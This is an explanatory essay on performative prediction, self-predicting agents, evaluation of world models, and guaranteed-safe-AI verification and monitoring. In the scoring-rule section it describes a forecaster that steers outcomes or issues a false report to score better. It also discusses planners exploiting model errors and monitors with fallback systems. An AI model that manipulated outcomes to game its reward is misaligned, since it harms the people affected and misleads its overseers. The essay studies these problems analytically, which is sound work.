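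The delivery robot's prediction that a door will open at noon does not affect whether it opens. The robot may be wrong because it lacks data, but none of these theorems rules out a correct prediction. This would change if the caretaker read the robot's planned route each morning and locked the doors along it to keep the robot out of the cleaners' way. Every route the robot published would then be blocked, although the robot could still privately predict which doors the caretaker would lock, and be right.

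## How to predict a world that reacts to the prediction

The caretaker who locks every door on the robot's published route makes a correct public forecast impossible. Most people are less stubborn, and a forecaster who knows how they will react can often publish a forecast that comes true.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation system that predicts a small country road will be the fastest way home from a concert. Many drivers take the road, and it jams. This forecast is self-defeating because it makes itself false. A forecast can also be self-fulfilling, which means it makes itself true. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default on a loan may charge a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely.

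### A forecast that allows for its own effect

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false. Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that Grunberg and Modigliani answered him in 1954 with *The Predictability of Social Events*, as did Herbert Simon with a paper on election forecasts.

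Some voters switch to the party that leads the polls, which researchers call the bandwagon effect, and others switch to the party that trails, the underdog effect. Published studies disagree about how strong these effects are, according to Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*. Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and loses 0.3 points to the underdog effect for every point by which the published forecast exceeds 50%. If the forecast is $P$, the candidate's actual share is

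$$R(P) = 0.60 - 0.3\,(P - 0.50).$$

Suppose a candidate gets 57% of the vote if a pollster publishes a forecast of 60%, and 57.9% if the forecast is 57%. A published forecast of 57.7% would be accurate, because the candidate would then get 57.7%.

A forecast that satisfies $R(P) = P$ is called a fixed point. When $P$ is a share of the vote, a fixed point exists if $R$ is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the result jump. A vote share must lie between 0 and 1, so the result can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1. The gap between result and forecast must then be zero at some forecast in that range. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this argument to several quantities at once. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains that Grunberg and Modigliani applied it to the price of a commodity, which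 depends on the price that suppliers expect.

If $R$ is not continuous, it may have no fixed point. The box that flashes the opposite colour to its forecast has only two possible inputs, so there is no forecast between them that could be correct. Votes come in whole numbers, so $R$ is not strictly continuous in a real election either. But if each small change in the forecast moves only a few votes, some forecast will still be correct to within those few votes.

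The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but a forecaster still has to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that this requires knowing $R$, including how many people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that at least one correct forecast exists in most self-defeating cases.

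Sometimes several different forecasts could each be correct. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding traffic are hermits, and savers in a bank run are trackers. If savers believe the forecaster and withdraw their money only when they expect others to, then either "there will be a run" or "there will be no run" would come true if announced, so the forecaster's choice determines whether there is a run.

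### Retraining on the results

A prediction is performative if it, or an action based on it, changes the outcome. A forecaster who doesn't know $R$ can publish a forecast, observe the result and revise the forecast, as developers do when they retrain a model on new data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which this process converges.

They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's error on a data point $z$, retraining gives

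$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\, \ell(z;\theta).$$

Retraining finds the model that performs best on the data that resulted from deploying the old one. A model is performatively stable if retraining leaves it unchanged.

In a simple version of the bank's problem, $\theta$ is the forecast percentage of customers who will default. The bank charges higher interest rates when its forecast is higher, so the average percentage who actually default is $10 + k\theta$. With squared error, the best new forecast is the average of the latest data, so $\theta_{t+1} = 10 + k\theta_t$. The bank starts from old records in which 10% defaulted.

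| Year | Forecast if $k = 0.5$ | Forecast if $k = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 36.4% |
| 4 | 18.8% | 53.7% |
| 5 | 19.4% | 74.4% |
| 6 | 19.7% | 99.3% |

With $k = 0.5$ the forecasts settle at 20%, where $10 + 0.5 \times 20 = 20$. With $k = 1.2$ they diverge, and the next forecast would be 129%, so the formula must break down before then. This is because each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the fixed point, $10/(1-k)$, by $k$, just as each step of a rollout can multiply an earlier error. For $k = 1.2$ the fixed point is −50%, which is impossible for a default rate, and the forecasts move away from it. With a negative $k$ the forecasts alternate above and below the fixed point, settling if $k$ is −0.5 and swinging more and more widely if it is −1.2.

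Perdomo and colleagues' theorem covers models with many parameters. It uses three quantities. The first, $\varepsilon$, limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the parameters. The second, $\gamma$, is the least curvature of the error as the parameters change, and the third, $\beta$, limits how fast the slope of the error can change as the parameters or the data change. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

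$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

For the bank, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2 and $\varepsilon$ is the size of $k$, so the condition is that $k$ lies between −1 and 1.

They also show that retraining can fail if any of the theorem's assumptions does not hold. If the error is linear in the parameters, for instance, the best model is always at one end of the allowed range. Even a very weak reaction can then make retraining alternate between the two ends forever.

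The theorem assumes that the world reacts to a given model in the same way every time, which Kehrenberg and colleagues describe as a lack of memory. But borrowers who default one year may still be in debt the next, so the bank can't count on the same response if it returns to an earlier forecast.

### Why a correct forecast can be a bad one to issue

At the stable forecast of 20%, the bank predicts the average default rate exactly, but twice as many customers default as would if it charged nothing for the predicted risk. If $k$ is 1.2 and the default rate is capped at 100%, the only fixed point is a forecast of 100%, at which every customer defaults.

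The correct forecast may not even have the lowest error. Write the forecast as a fraction, so that a share $q = 0.1 + 0.5\theta$ of customers default, and count each outcome as 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment. The average squared error is

$$(q - \theta)^2 + q(1 - q) = 0.10 + 0.30\,\theta.$$

The first term on the left is the error about the average, and the second comes from not knowing which customers will default. The stable forecast, $\theta = 0.2$, has an error of 0.16. A forecast of zero has a lower error, 0.10, even though 10% of customers then default. Lower interest rates make repayment more common, so individual outcomes become easier to predict.

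Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest error on the data that results from its own use. In this case the optimal forecast also happens to help customers. But with $k = 1.2$, forecasting that everyone will default gives zero error, so a bank that cared only about accuracy would choose that forecast. Developers therefore have to include the outcomes they want in the quantity they minimise.

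Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close if the world reacts weakly and the error has enough curvature and does not change too fast with the data. In other cases, retraining can converge to the worst model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples in which the only stable model has the largest error of any model, when each is measured on the data that results from its own use.

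Perdomo's 2025 paper shows that calibration has the same problem. Suppose an event happens with probability $p + 0.01$ if the forecast $p$ is at most 0.5, and with probability $p - 0.01$ if it is higher. No single forecast is correct, because the reaction jumps at 0.5. But a forecaster can toss a coin to choose between 0.5 and a number just above it. The event then happens about half the time, which matches the average forecast. The average squared error of this method is 0.25, the largest possible in the example. A forecast of 0 would have an error of 0.01, because the event would then happen 1% of the time.

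The coin toss removes the need for continuity in general. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always find a nearly calibrated rule if the forecasts affect the outcomes but not the information used to make them. The forecaster makes $n$ forecasts, choosing a rule for each so that earlier errors tend to cancel, and then picks one of these rules at random for each new case. With standard methods, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, however the outcomes react. Morgenstern was therefore wrong to think that feedback by itself rules out valid forecasts, though a forecast that is valid in this sense can still be of little use.

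Finding an optimal forecast is harder than finding a stable one. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that a developer can check stability using only the data that the current model produces, but checking optimality requires knowing how the world would react to every other model. A bank that has settled at 20% could not tell from its records that a forecast of zero has a lower error. It would have to try that forecast or already know how customers respond.

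A forecaster rewarded for accuracy has a reason to influence the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) distinguishes two ways of improving a forecast. A forecaster can adjust its report while treating the outcome's probability as fixed, which is how retraining finds stable forecasts. If it also accounts for how its report changes that probability, it moves toward the report with the best expected score, which may be false. A developer who wants honest forecasts should use training that treats the probability as fixed.

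Some forecasts are useful because they let people prevent the predicted outcome. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate, then give those students extra help. If the help works, the predictions turn out wrong. A model that takes the help as an input can avoid this error by predicting the outcome both with and without it. Similarly, the bank could predict defaults separately for each interest rate.

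This does not solve the whole problem, because people may also react to the model itself. Loan applicants who learn which payment patterns the bank's model scores highly can adopt those patterns without becoming any more likely to repay. The relationship between payment patterns and repayment that the model learned from past customers then no longer holds.

### The Lucas critique

Governments have the same difficulty with models of the economy. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated under one policy can't be trusted to predict the effects of another, because people change their expectations when the policy changes. Perdomo calls this critique a turning point in macroeconomics and treats predictions that alter behaviour as its central problem.

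As an illustration, suppose unemployment depends on how far inflation exceeds what people expected:

$$u = 5 - (i - e),$$

where $u$ is the unemployment rate, $i$ is inflation and $e$ is expected inflation, all in percent. For years, people have expected 2%, and actual inflation has varied between 1% and 3%. A model trained on these years will find that each extra point of inflation goes with one point less unemployment. It will fit the data perfectly and pass tests on further data from the same years.

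A planner using the model could propose raising inflation to 5% to lower unemployment to 2%. This might work briefly, but once people expect 5% inflation, unemployment returns to 5% and the country is left with higher inflation. The model left out expectations because they had never changed in its data.

A model that includes $e$ gives the right answer under both policies if the modeller knows how people form their expectations. The fixed-point argument required similar knowledge. Neither the government nor the bank can get this knowledge from records made under a single policy.

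### Learners that model one another

The people described so far react according to a fixed rule. Prediction becomes harder when those being predicted are also learning to predict. For example, suppose two delivery robots each choose the left or right corridor every morning and block each other if they choose the same one. Each robot assumes that the other has fixed habits, so it counts the other's past choices and takes the corridor the other has used less. If the counts are equal, it goes left.

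On the first day, both robots go left. On the second, each has a record of the other going left, so both go right. The counts are then equal, so both go left again. They block each other every day. Each estimates that the other goes left half the time, which is right on average but misses the alternation. More data will not help, because neither robot's model allows for the other one learning too.

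A learning problem is realizable if the true world is among the learner's hypotheses, as many guarantees for Bayesian learning assume. One of these guarantees takes a single line to derive. Let the learner give each hypothesis $\nu$ a starting weight $w_\nu$, and let $\nu(x)$ be the probability of a sequence of observations $x$ under that hypothesis. The learner's own probability for the sequence is

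$$\xi(x) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x) \;\ge\; w_\mu\,\mu(x),$$

where $\mu$ is the true world. The inequality holds because the true world is one of the terms in the sum. If its weight is 1/1,024, the learner never gives the observations less than 1/1,024 of their true probability. Its total loss compared with someone who knew the truth is therefore at most 10 bits, however long it keeps predicting. If the truth has a weight of zero, the guarantee disappears.

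Game theorists say that a learner's beliefs contain a grain of truth if the learner assigns positive probability to the other agents' true behaviour. This is hard to arrange when the other agents are as capable as the learner. A learner that weighs every hypothesis in a set is usually more complex than any hypothesis in it, so the set does not contain a copy of the learner.

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, has this problem. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, but as Demski and Garrabrant point out, no computer program can carry out AIXI's own calculation. An environment containing a second AIXI is therefore outside the first one's hypotheses. Expanding the hypotheses to include the second AIXI would create a more complex learner, which would have the same problem with a copy of itself.

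### Reflective oracles

Two programs can't predict each other just by running each other's code, because each would have to finish the other's calculation before its own. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) avoids this problem with an oracle, an imaginary device that programs can query. A program gives the oracle the code of some program $M$ and a probability $p$. The oracle returns 1 if $M$ outputs 1 with probability above $p$, and 0 if $M$ outputs 0 with probability above $1-p$. If the probability of a 1 is exactly $p$, the oracle may return 0 or 1 at random. $M$ can query the same oracle, even about itself.

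Suppose a program queries an oracle on whether the program will output 1 with probability above 0.5, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability $q$, the program outputs 1 with probability $1-q$.

- If $1-q$ were above 0.5, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time. Then $q$ would be 1 and $1-q$ would be 0, which is a contradiction.
- If $1-q$ were below 0.5, the oracle would have to answer 0 every time. Then $1-q$ would be 1, which is also a contradiction.
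- If $q$ is 0.5, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

The program's response jumps from one extreme to the other when the answer is definite. Randomising the answer makes the response change smoothly with $q$, which restores the continuity required for the fixed-point argument. *Reflective Oracles* proves that a single oracle can meet these conditions for all programs at once.

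The oracle still can't predict what the program will do on a particular occasion, because the program contradicts every answer it gets. The oracle can only be right about the probability. If the two delivery robots each query the oracle about where the other is more likely to go, three outcomes are consistent: the first robot goes left and the second goes right, the reverse happens, or both choose at random and block each other half the time. The theorem does not determine which outcome occurs.

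*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses such an oracle to give Bayesian learners a grain of truth. The learners' hypotheses include every environment that a program with access to the oracle could generate. The paper proves that a program with the same access can also compute the best policy for a Bayesian agent that considers all these hypotheses. An environment containing another such agent is therefore among the hypotheses, and the learner doesn't have to be more complex than the world it is learning about.

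The main limitation is that no real computer can act as a reflective oracle for all programs. The agents must also use the same oracle, which determines in advance how they resolve cases with several consistent answers. Two real robots whose designers resolved those cases differently could still block each other. The guarantee also covers only predictions of what actually happens, so an agent may stay wrong about how others would respond to an action it never tries.

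### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on this work with agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent, its environment and any other agents. The most general version considers all computable universes, gives more weight to simpler ones and uses reflective oracles to ensure a grain of truth. The paper shows that such agents can make consistent predictions about one another, even though each prediction depends on the others.

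An agent that predicts itself can use its own behaviour as evidence about similar agents. Meulemans and colleagues illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same AI agent. Suppose, for example, that each copy gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Let $c$ be the probability that the other copy makes the same choice, whichever choice that is. Cooperating earns $3c$ points on average, and defecting earns $c + 5(1-c)$, so cooperating is better if $c$ is above 5/7, or about 71%.

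Classical game theory rejects this calculation because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's, and defecting earns more points whatever the other copy does. Meulemans and colleagues side with evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by the outcomes one would expect on learning that one had taken it. Causal decision theory considers only what the action brings about. They defend the evidential approach for agents that really are similar, such as those built from the same base model. Philosophers still disagree about which theory is right, and consistent predictions alone don't settle the matter.

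The approach therefore requires a disputed theory of choice as well as the oracle. The agent must also judge similarity correctly, because if it overestimates $c$, it will cooperate with opponents that defect. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents choose nearly the best response to their own beliefs, but those beliefs can still be wrong about choices the agents don't make. An agent that becomes certain of its own action also faces the 0/0 problem when it evaluates the alternatives.

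### Mistaking an action for evidence

Many current AI systems use a single network to predict both actions and observations. Such a network can also control a robot by predicting the next action, which the robot then carries out. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) shows that this can produce "delusions", in which an agent mistakes its own actions for evidence about its task.

In the earlier sticky-door example, half the doors are locked and an unlocked one opens on 80% of pushes. The recordings show a caretaker who knows which doors are locked. Each time he is at a closed door, he pushes it with probability 0.9 if it is unlocked and 0.1 if it is locked, and otherwise walks around it. His knowledge is a confounder, so a push in these recordings is good evidence that the door is unlocked.

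The robot doesn't know which doors are locked. A network trained on the recordings gives a push a probability of 0.5 at first, so the robot pushes about half the time. If the door stays shut, the network's odds that it is unlocked become

$$\frac{P(\text{push} \mid \text{unlocked})}{P(\text{push} \mid \text{locked})} \times \frac{P(\text{shut} \mid \text{unlocked})}{P(\text{shut} \mid \text{locked})} = \frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.2}{1} = 1.8.$$

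The failed push should have lowered the robot's estimate of the odds that the door is unlocked. But the network treats the push as if the caretaker had chosen it, so the estimate rises. Each further failed push multiplies the odds by 1.8 again and makes another push more likely.

| Failed pushes | Network's probability that the door is unlocked | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
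| 1 | 64% | 17% |
| 3 | 85% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 95% | 0.03% |

The network's figures are correct for the caretaker. If he pushes a door three times and it doesn't open, the door is probably unlocked but sticking. The figures are wrong for the robot, because its pushes don't depend on whether the door is locked.

Ortega and colleagues correct this by treating each action as a causal intervention once the agent has chosen it. This removes the first fraction from the calculation above, so the agent learns about the door only from what happens after the push. The odds after one failure are then 0.2, which gives the correct probability of 17%.

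This correction requires a causal model that separates the effects of an action from the reasons for it, and recordings of the caretaker alone don't provide one. Ortega and colleagues propose training in which the teacher indicates what he would have done in the learner's situation. The robot could push doors itself while the caretaker, who knows about the locks, names the action he would take. The network learns to predict his advice from a history of the robot's own pushes, which don't reflect what he knows about the locks. This training is more demanding than collecting recordings because it requires a teacher to be present.

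The correction is unnecessary if nothing hidden influences both the recorded actions and the observations. If the robot could see the same lock indicator as the caretaker, it would learn nothing more about the lock from his pushes. Ortega and colleagues expect that delusions would not significantly affect many practical applications.

Their advice differs from that of Meulemans and colleagues, whose agents deliberately use their own actions as evidence, because the correlations in the two cases have different sources. Two copies of an agent choose alike because they run the same program, and this remains true when one of them acts. The correlation between pushes and unlocked doors comes from the caretaker's knowledge, so it disappears when the robot chooses. A developer can check for this by letting the robot choose for itself and counting how many of the doors it pushes are unlocked. If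 half are, the robot's decision to push contains no information about the lock.

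## How to test whether a model can be relied on

Counting how many of the robot's chosen doors are unlocked tests one assumption of its model. A developer relying on the model for a whole job needs other tests too, and a good result on one may reveal little about how the model will do on the others. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the tests that researchers use into eight levels.

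| Level | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does the video look real? | Image-quality scores, human preference |
| 1 | Does the prediction match a recording kept out of training? | Error in pixels or latent states |
| 2 | Does the video match the instruction and the scene? | Ratings by people or by another AI model |
| 3 | Does the video obey everyday physics? | Checks for vanishing or overlapping objects |
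| 4 | Does a different action change the outcome correctly? | Several actions tried from the same start |
| 5 | Does the model predict success and reward correctly? | Predicted against actual success |
| 6 | Does the model rank policies correctly? | Ranking in the model against ranking in the world |
| 7 | Do decisions improve when an agent uses the model? | Success with and without the model |

The levels don't form a single scale, since a JEPA model that never produces a picture has no score at level 0 but may still be good for planning. Yu and colleagues therefore ask developers to state the tasks, policies, type of action, horizon and intended use before testing. This "decision contract" has the same role for world models as Parker's stated purpose has for scientific models.

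### Why a good match with recordings is not enough

Suppose that in 95% of the corridor recordings the robot pushes a door and it opens, and in the other 5% the robot waits and the door stays shut. A model that ignores the action and always predicts an open door will predict about 95% of new recordings correctly. It will be wrong every time the robot waits, so a planner can't use it to decide whether to push.

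A tester can expose this fault by running two trials with the robot and door in the same starting position, one in which the robot pushes the door and one in which it waits, and comparing both results with the model's predictions. Recordings can replace this experiment only if they include enough examples of each action and no unrecorded factor influenced both the actions and the outcomes. When a model is trained on videos of people, another network usually has to estimate the actions, so a test of the model also tests those estimates.

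The same caution applies to tests that turn generated video into robot movements. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes one, RoboWM-Bench, which extracts actions from a generated video and checks whether they work when executed. Yu and colleagues report that video quality did not reliably predict success on this test.

### Ranking policies

Many developers want a model that can replace slow trials on a real robot. If they only need to choose between policies, the model only has to rank them correctly. Suppose three policies succeed in 20%, 50% and 80% of real trials, and the model predicts 60%, 70% and 75%. The model ranks them correctly, although its first prediction is 40 points too high. A developer could use it to pick the best policy, but not to decide whether the second is good enough for a job that requires a 70% success rate.

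*ProWorld* (2026) compared success in its model with real success for 12 combinations of policy and task. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship, compared with 0.67 and 0.33 for two other models. Adding recordings of failures to the training data had raised the correlation only slightly, from 0.93, but it made the model less likely to show failing policies as successful. The best-fit line implied that a policy that always fails would appear to succeed 18% of the time before the recordings were added and 11% afterwards. A developer who checked only the correlation would have learned little about this improvement.

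Mixing tasks can also make such a correlation overstate how well a model can choose between policies. If some tasks are easy for every policy and others are hard, a model can score well by recognising the easy tasks. A small set of policies provides little evidence, since a model that guesses at random will put three policies in the right order one time in six.

Even if a model ranks policies reliably in a test, that result applies only to policies like the ones tested. A policy that a developer later improves inside the model may be too different from them.

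### Visual quality and success in World-in-World

The most direct test is to let an agent use the model and count how often the agent succeeds. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested video generators and models built for robots this way, in a closed loop where the agent acts, observes the result and plans again.

At each step, a separate policy proposes several plans. The world model generates a video of what would follow from each, and a scoring program chooses one of the plans. The agent then executes that plan, or its first part, in a simulated environment. Some models accept movement commands, while others need a text description, so an interface translates each plan into the form the model accepts.

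The agent had four kinds of task: identify a partly hidden object (551 trials), find where a photograph was taken (144), answer questions about a building (184) and control a robot arm (200). The table shows success on three of them when a vision-language model proposed the plans. Wan2.1 (14 billion parameters) and SVD (1.5 billion) are video generators. "Retrained" means the researchers trained them further on recordings of actions and their results.

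| World model | Identify object | Find place | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 35.4% | 44.5% |
| Wan2.1, as released | 58.3% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| Wan2.1, retrained | 62.6% | 45.1% | not reported |
| SVD, as released | 57.7% | 40.3% | 44.0% |
| SVD, retrained | 61.0% | 43.1% | 46.5% |

The retrained SVD did better than the released Wan2.1 on all three tasks, though it is about a ninth the size. Across models, success at identifying objects rose with controllability, measured by how closely the predicted picture matched the real one after an action. High visual quality did not guarantee success. Zhang and colleagues conclude that further training on actions helps more than starting from a better video generator.

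The results only partly support this. The best object-identification result, 64.8%, came from Runway Gen4, a commercial generator used without retraining. Several of the gaps are also small. On the robot arm, the retrained SVD succeeded in 93 of 200 trials instead of 89, a difference that could easily be chance.

Other studies agree, though, that attractive video is a poor guide to reliability. In *WorldArena* (2026), the commercial generators Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 had the highest visual scores but showed limited gains on robot-specific measures. *GigaWorld-1* reports that control over the robot's movements and consistency in long rollouts mattered more than short-term realism for evaluating policies.

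The success rate in a closed loop measures the whole system, including the policy that proposes plans. Zhang and colleagues found that the same retrained SVD raised the robot arm's success rate by about 2 points when a vision-language model proposed the plans, and by about 21 points, from 24.0% to 44.7%, when a weaker policy did. A developer who saw only one of these results could badly misjudge how useful the world model is.

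### Testing the plans that the planner prefers

In World-in-World, more use of the model helped. Raising the average number of generated videos per trial from 3 to 11 increased SVD's success at identifying objects from 53.4% to 61.0%. But a sensible policy had proposed the plans, so the search had little opportunity to find the model's worst errors. To look for those errors, Yu and colleagues recommend measuring the exploitability gap,

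$$\hat{J}(\hat{\pi}) - J(\hat{\pi}),$$

where $\hat{\pi}$ is a policy that someone has optimised inside the model, $\hat{J}$ is its predicted value and $J$ is its value in the world. If a policy succeeds in 90% of trials in the model and 55% of real ones, the gap is 35 points. A large gap means that optimisation has found plans that work only in the model.

Yu and colleagues found essentially no reports of this gap among roughly forty studies of world models for training, testing or controlling agents. Only about a dozen tested how well a model ranks policies. The studies most commonly reported a comparison with held-out recordings and a final success rate, which together don't show how much the world model contributed. Yu and colleagues based their count on the measures listed in their survey tables, so they may have missed some results in appendices.

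For real robots, where trials are expensive, they suggest a minimum of three tests: trying a few pairs of different actions from the same start, comparing three to five policies, and trying the plans the model scores highest. They admit this is much weaker than a full search for exploitable errors.

### Calibration before and after selection

A planner could avoid some of these errors if the model estimated the probability that each plan is safe. Developers usually check whether such probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 99% of the plans given a 99% probability of being safe are safe.

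Suppose the delivery robot's planner considers 1,000 plans, and the model gives each one a 99% chance of being safe. Of these, 990 are safe, and the other 10 would take the robot into a glass partition that the model represents as an open gap. The model is perfectly calibrated over the 1,000 plans even though it is wrong about the glass.

The planner chooses the plan with the shortest predicted time. Driving through the gap would be a shortcut, so the 10 dangerous plans have the shortest predicted times. The robot therefore hits the glass on every trip, although only 1% of the plans are dangerous.

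A weaker preference also raises the risk. If the planner is ten times as likely to choose any given dangerous plan as any given safe one, the chance of a collision is $100/(100 + 990)$, or 9%. If it is a hundred times as likely, the chance is 50%. The risk stays at 1% only if the planner's preferences are unrelated to the model's error.

In symbols, ordinary calibration requires that

$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{rated } p) = p, \qquad \text{whereas the robot needs} \qquad P(\text{safe} \mid \text{rated } p, \text{ chosen}) = p.$$

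Testing plans at random would probably miss the problem. If the developer tried 100 of the 1,000 plans, there would be about a 35% chance that none would cross the glass, and a single collision would match the expected rate of 1%. Trying the planner's ten highest-ranked plans, slowly and under supervision, would reveal the fault at once. The developer would have to repeat this test after changing the model or the planner, because either change can alter which plans rank highest.

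Yu and colleagues also suggest testing whether a planner does better when it rejects plans with uncertain outcomes. Rejecting them would help if the model's predictions were less certain for the glass than for ordinary floor, but not if every network in an ensemble made the same mistake.

### Safety guarantees relative to a world model

Tests are least informative about rare failures. If a self-driving car fails once per million miles on average, it has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure. To show with 95% confidence that it fails no more than once per million miles, testers would need to drive it about 3 million miles without a failure. The result may become outdated if, for example, other drivers learn to behave more aggressively around such cars.

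That example of changing behaviour comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, in which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that dangerous AI systems need stronger evidence than tests can provide. In their approach, a world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it will not.

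Such a proof can cover every situation the model allows, including ones that nobody has tested, but not situations the model leaves out. If the model treats glass as an open gap, a verifier could prove that the robot's shortcut is safe.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want models that experts can inspect and that represent what their makers don't know. Probabilities can express some of this uncertainty. People are too complex to model both accurately and understandably, so for them Dalrymple and colleagues propose nondeterminism, in which the model lists possible behaviours without giving them probabilities. The proof then has to hold for every behaviour listed.

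Suppose the delivery robot must never touch a person while it is moving. It drives at 1 m/s and can stop in half a second, over a distance of 0.25 m. In the model, people can walk in any direction at up to 2 m/s, so a person can cover at most 1 m while the robot brakes. If the robot brakes whenever anyone comes within 1.5 m, it will always stop in time, and proving this doesn't require predicting where anyone will go.

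But someone running at 4 m/s would cover 2 m in that half second and could reach the robot before it stopped. The robot might also not detect a person until they step out of a doorway less than 1.5 m away. The modeller can include these cases, but the robot would then have to move very slowly past every door.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) had already noted that a model that allows more behaviour than can really occur may produce so many false alarms that verification becomes useless. A conservative model is helpful only if it rules out enough behaviour for the robot to do its job, and everything it rules out must really be impossible.

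Dalrymple and colleagues propose adjusting the guarantee when a model may sometimes be wrong. If the chance of a model error is at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a plan that is provably safe for $n$ steps should be safe in the real world with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For a plan of 1,000 steps, this bound is only 37% if $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand, but 99.9% if it is one in a million. The limit on errors must also hold for the plan the agent chooses. An error rate measured on ordinary plans is not enough, just as the 1% figure did not apply to the robot's shortcuts.

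### The objection that the world is too complicated

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that mathematical proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the lander's software was free of certain faults, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions to software.

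Living things are much harder to model than a lander's software. Dickson notes that in 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single simplified cell, and that a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. He concludes that nobody will soon be able to prove that an arbitrary piece of DNA is harmless. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar criticism in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, although he welcomes the use of AI to write verified software.

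Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They answer that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. They add that if an AI system could reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, it would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible.

This second argument is weaker than it looks, because a dangerous system needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do. The system's own model could also be accurate but too hard for the people checking it to understand.

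### Narrow domains and monitoring

A better reply is to prove a narrower claim. A commenter on Dickson's article points out that Dalrymple and colleagues' examples include DNA-making machines that provably cannot produce certain pathogens. The proof has to show that the machine won't make any sequence on a list, which doesn't require simulating a human body. It gives no protection against a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

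Other suggested targets include translating a program into another programming language without changing what it does, and computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. In these cases, people have designed most of the relevant world and can describe it precisely. It is much harder to set bounds on what a person might do after a conversation with a chatbot. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the approach's advocates, asks how anyone could build a conservative model of human psychology. A modeller can measure how fast people can walk, but nobody has proposed a comparable limit on how they respond to persuasion.

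For systems that work among people, Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring. A self-driving car would check as it drives whether its model's assumptions still hold. If they didn't, it would switch to a backup system with fewer goals and weaker assumptions, such as one that only stops the car.

Monitoring is useful even when developers have a guarantee, because the guarantee is conditional. The proof shows that the car is safe if the proof's assumptions hold, and the monitor checks whether they do. Another commenter on the same reply overlooks this, calling monitoring an excellent idea but saying that it would be pointless if developers really had a guarantee.

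The monitor still has to detect a problem early enough for the backup to work. The delivery robot could stop for anyone moving faster than 2 m/s, but it would have to start braking when a runner at 4 m/s is 2.25 m away. If the runner is behind a door at that point, a monitor that relies on the robot's camera can't detect them in time. Narrow domains and monitoring make some guarantees practical, but a proof about a model is still not a proof about an open environment.

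### Where the work stands in 2026

Researchers have demonstrated parts of the approach. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites methods that measure how much error an abstraction introduces, and others that use a learned model to update a policy and guarantee that the new policy performs no worse than the old one. In the paper, a general agent that learns a model and verifies its behaviour is still a goal for future research. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* likewise calls making neural networks' predictions verifiable by people an open engineering challenge. It argues that making a few latent quantities, such as speed, readable is not enough without methods from control theory or formal verification.

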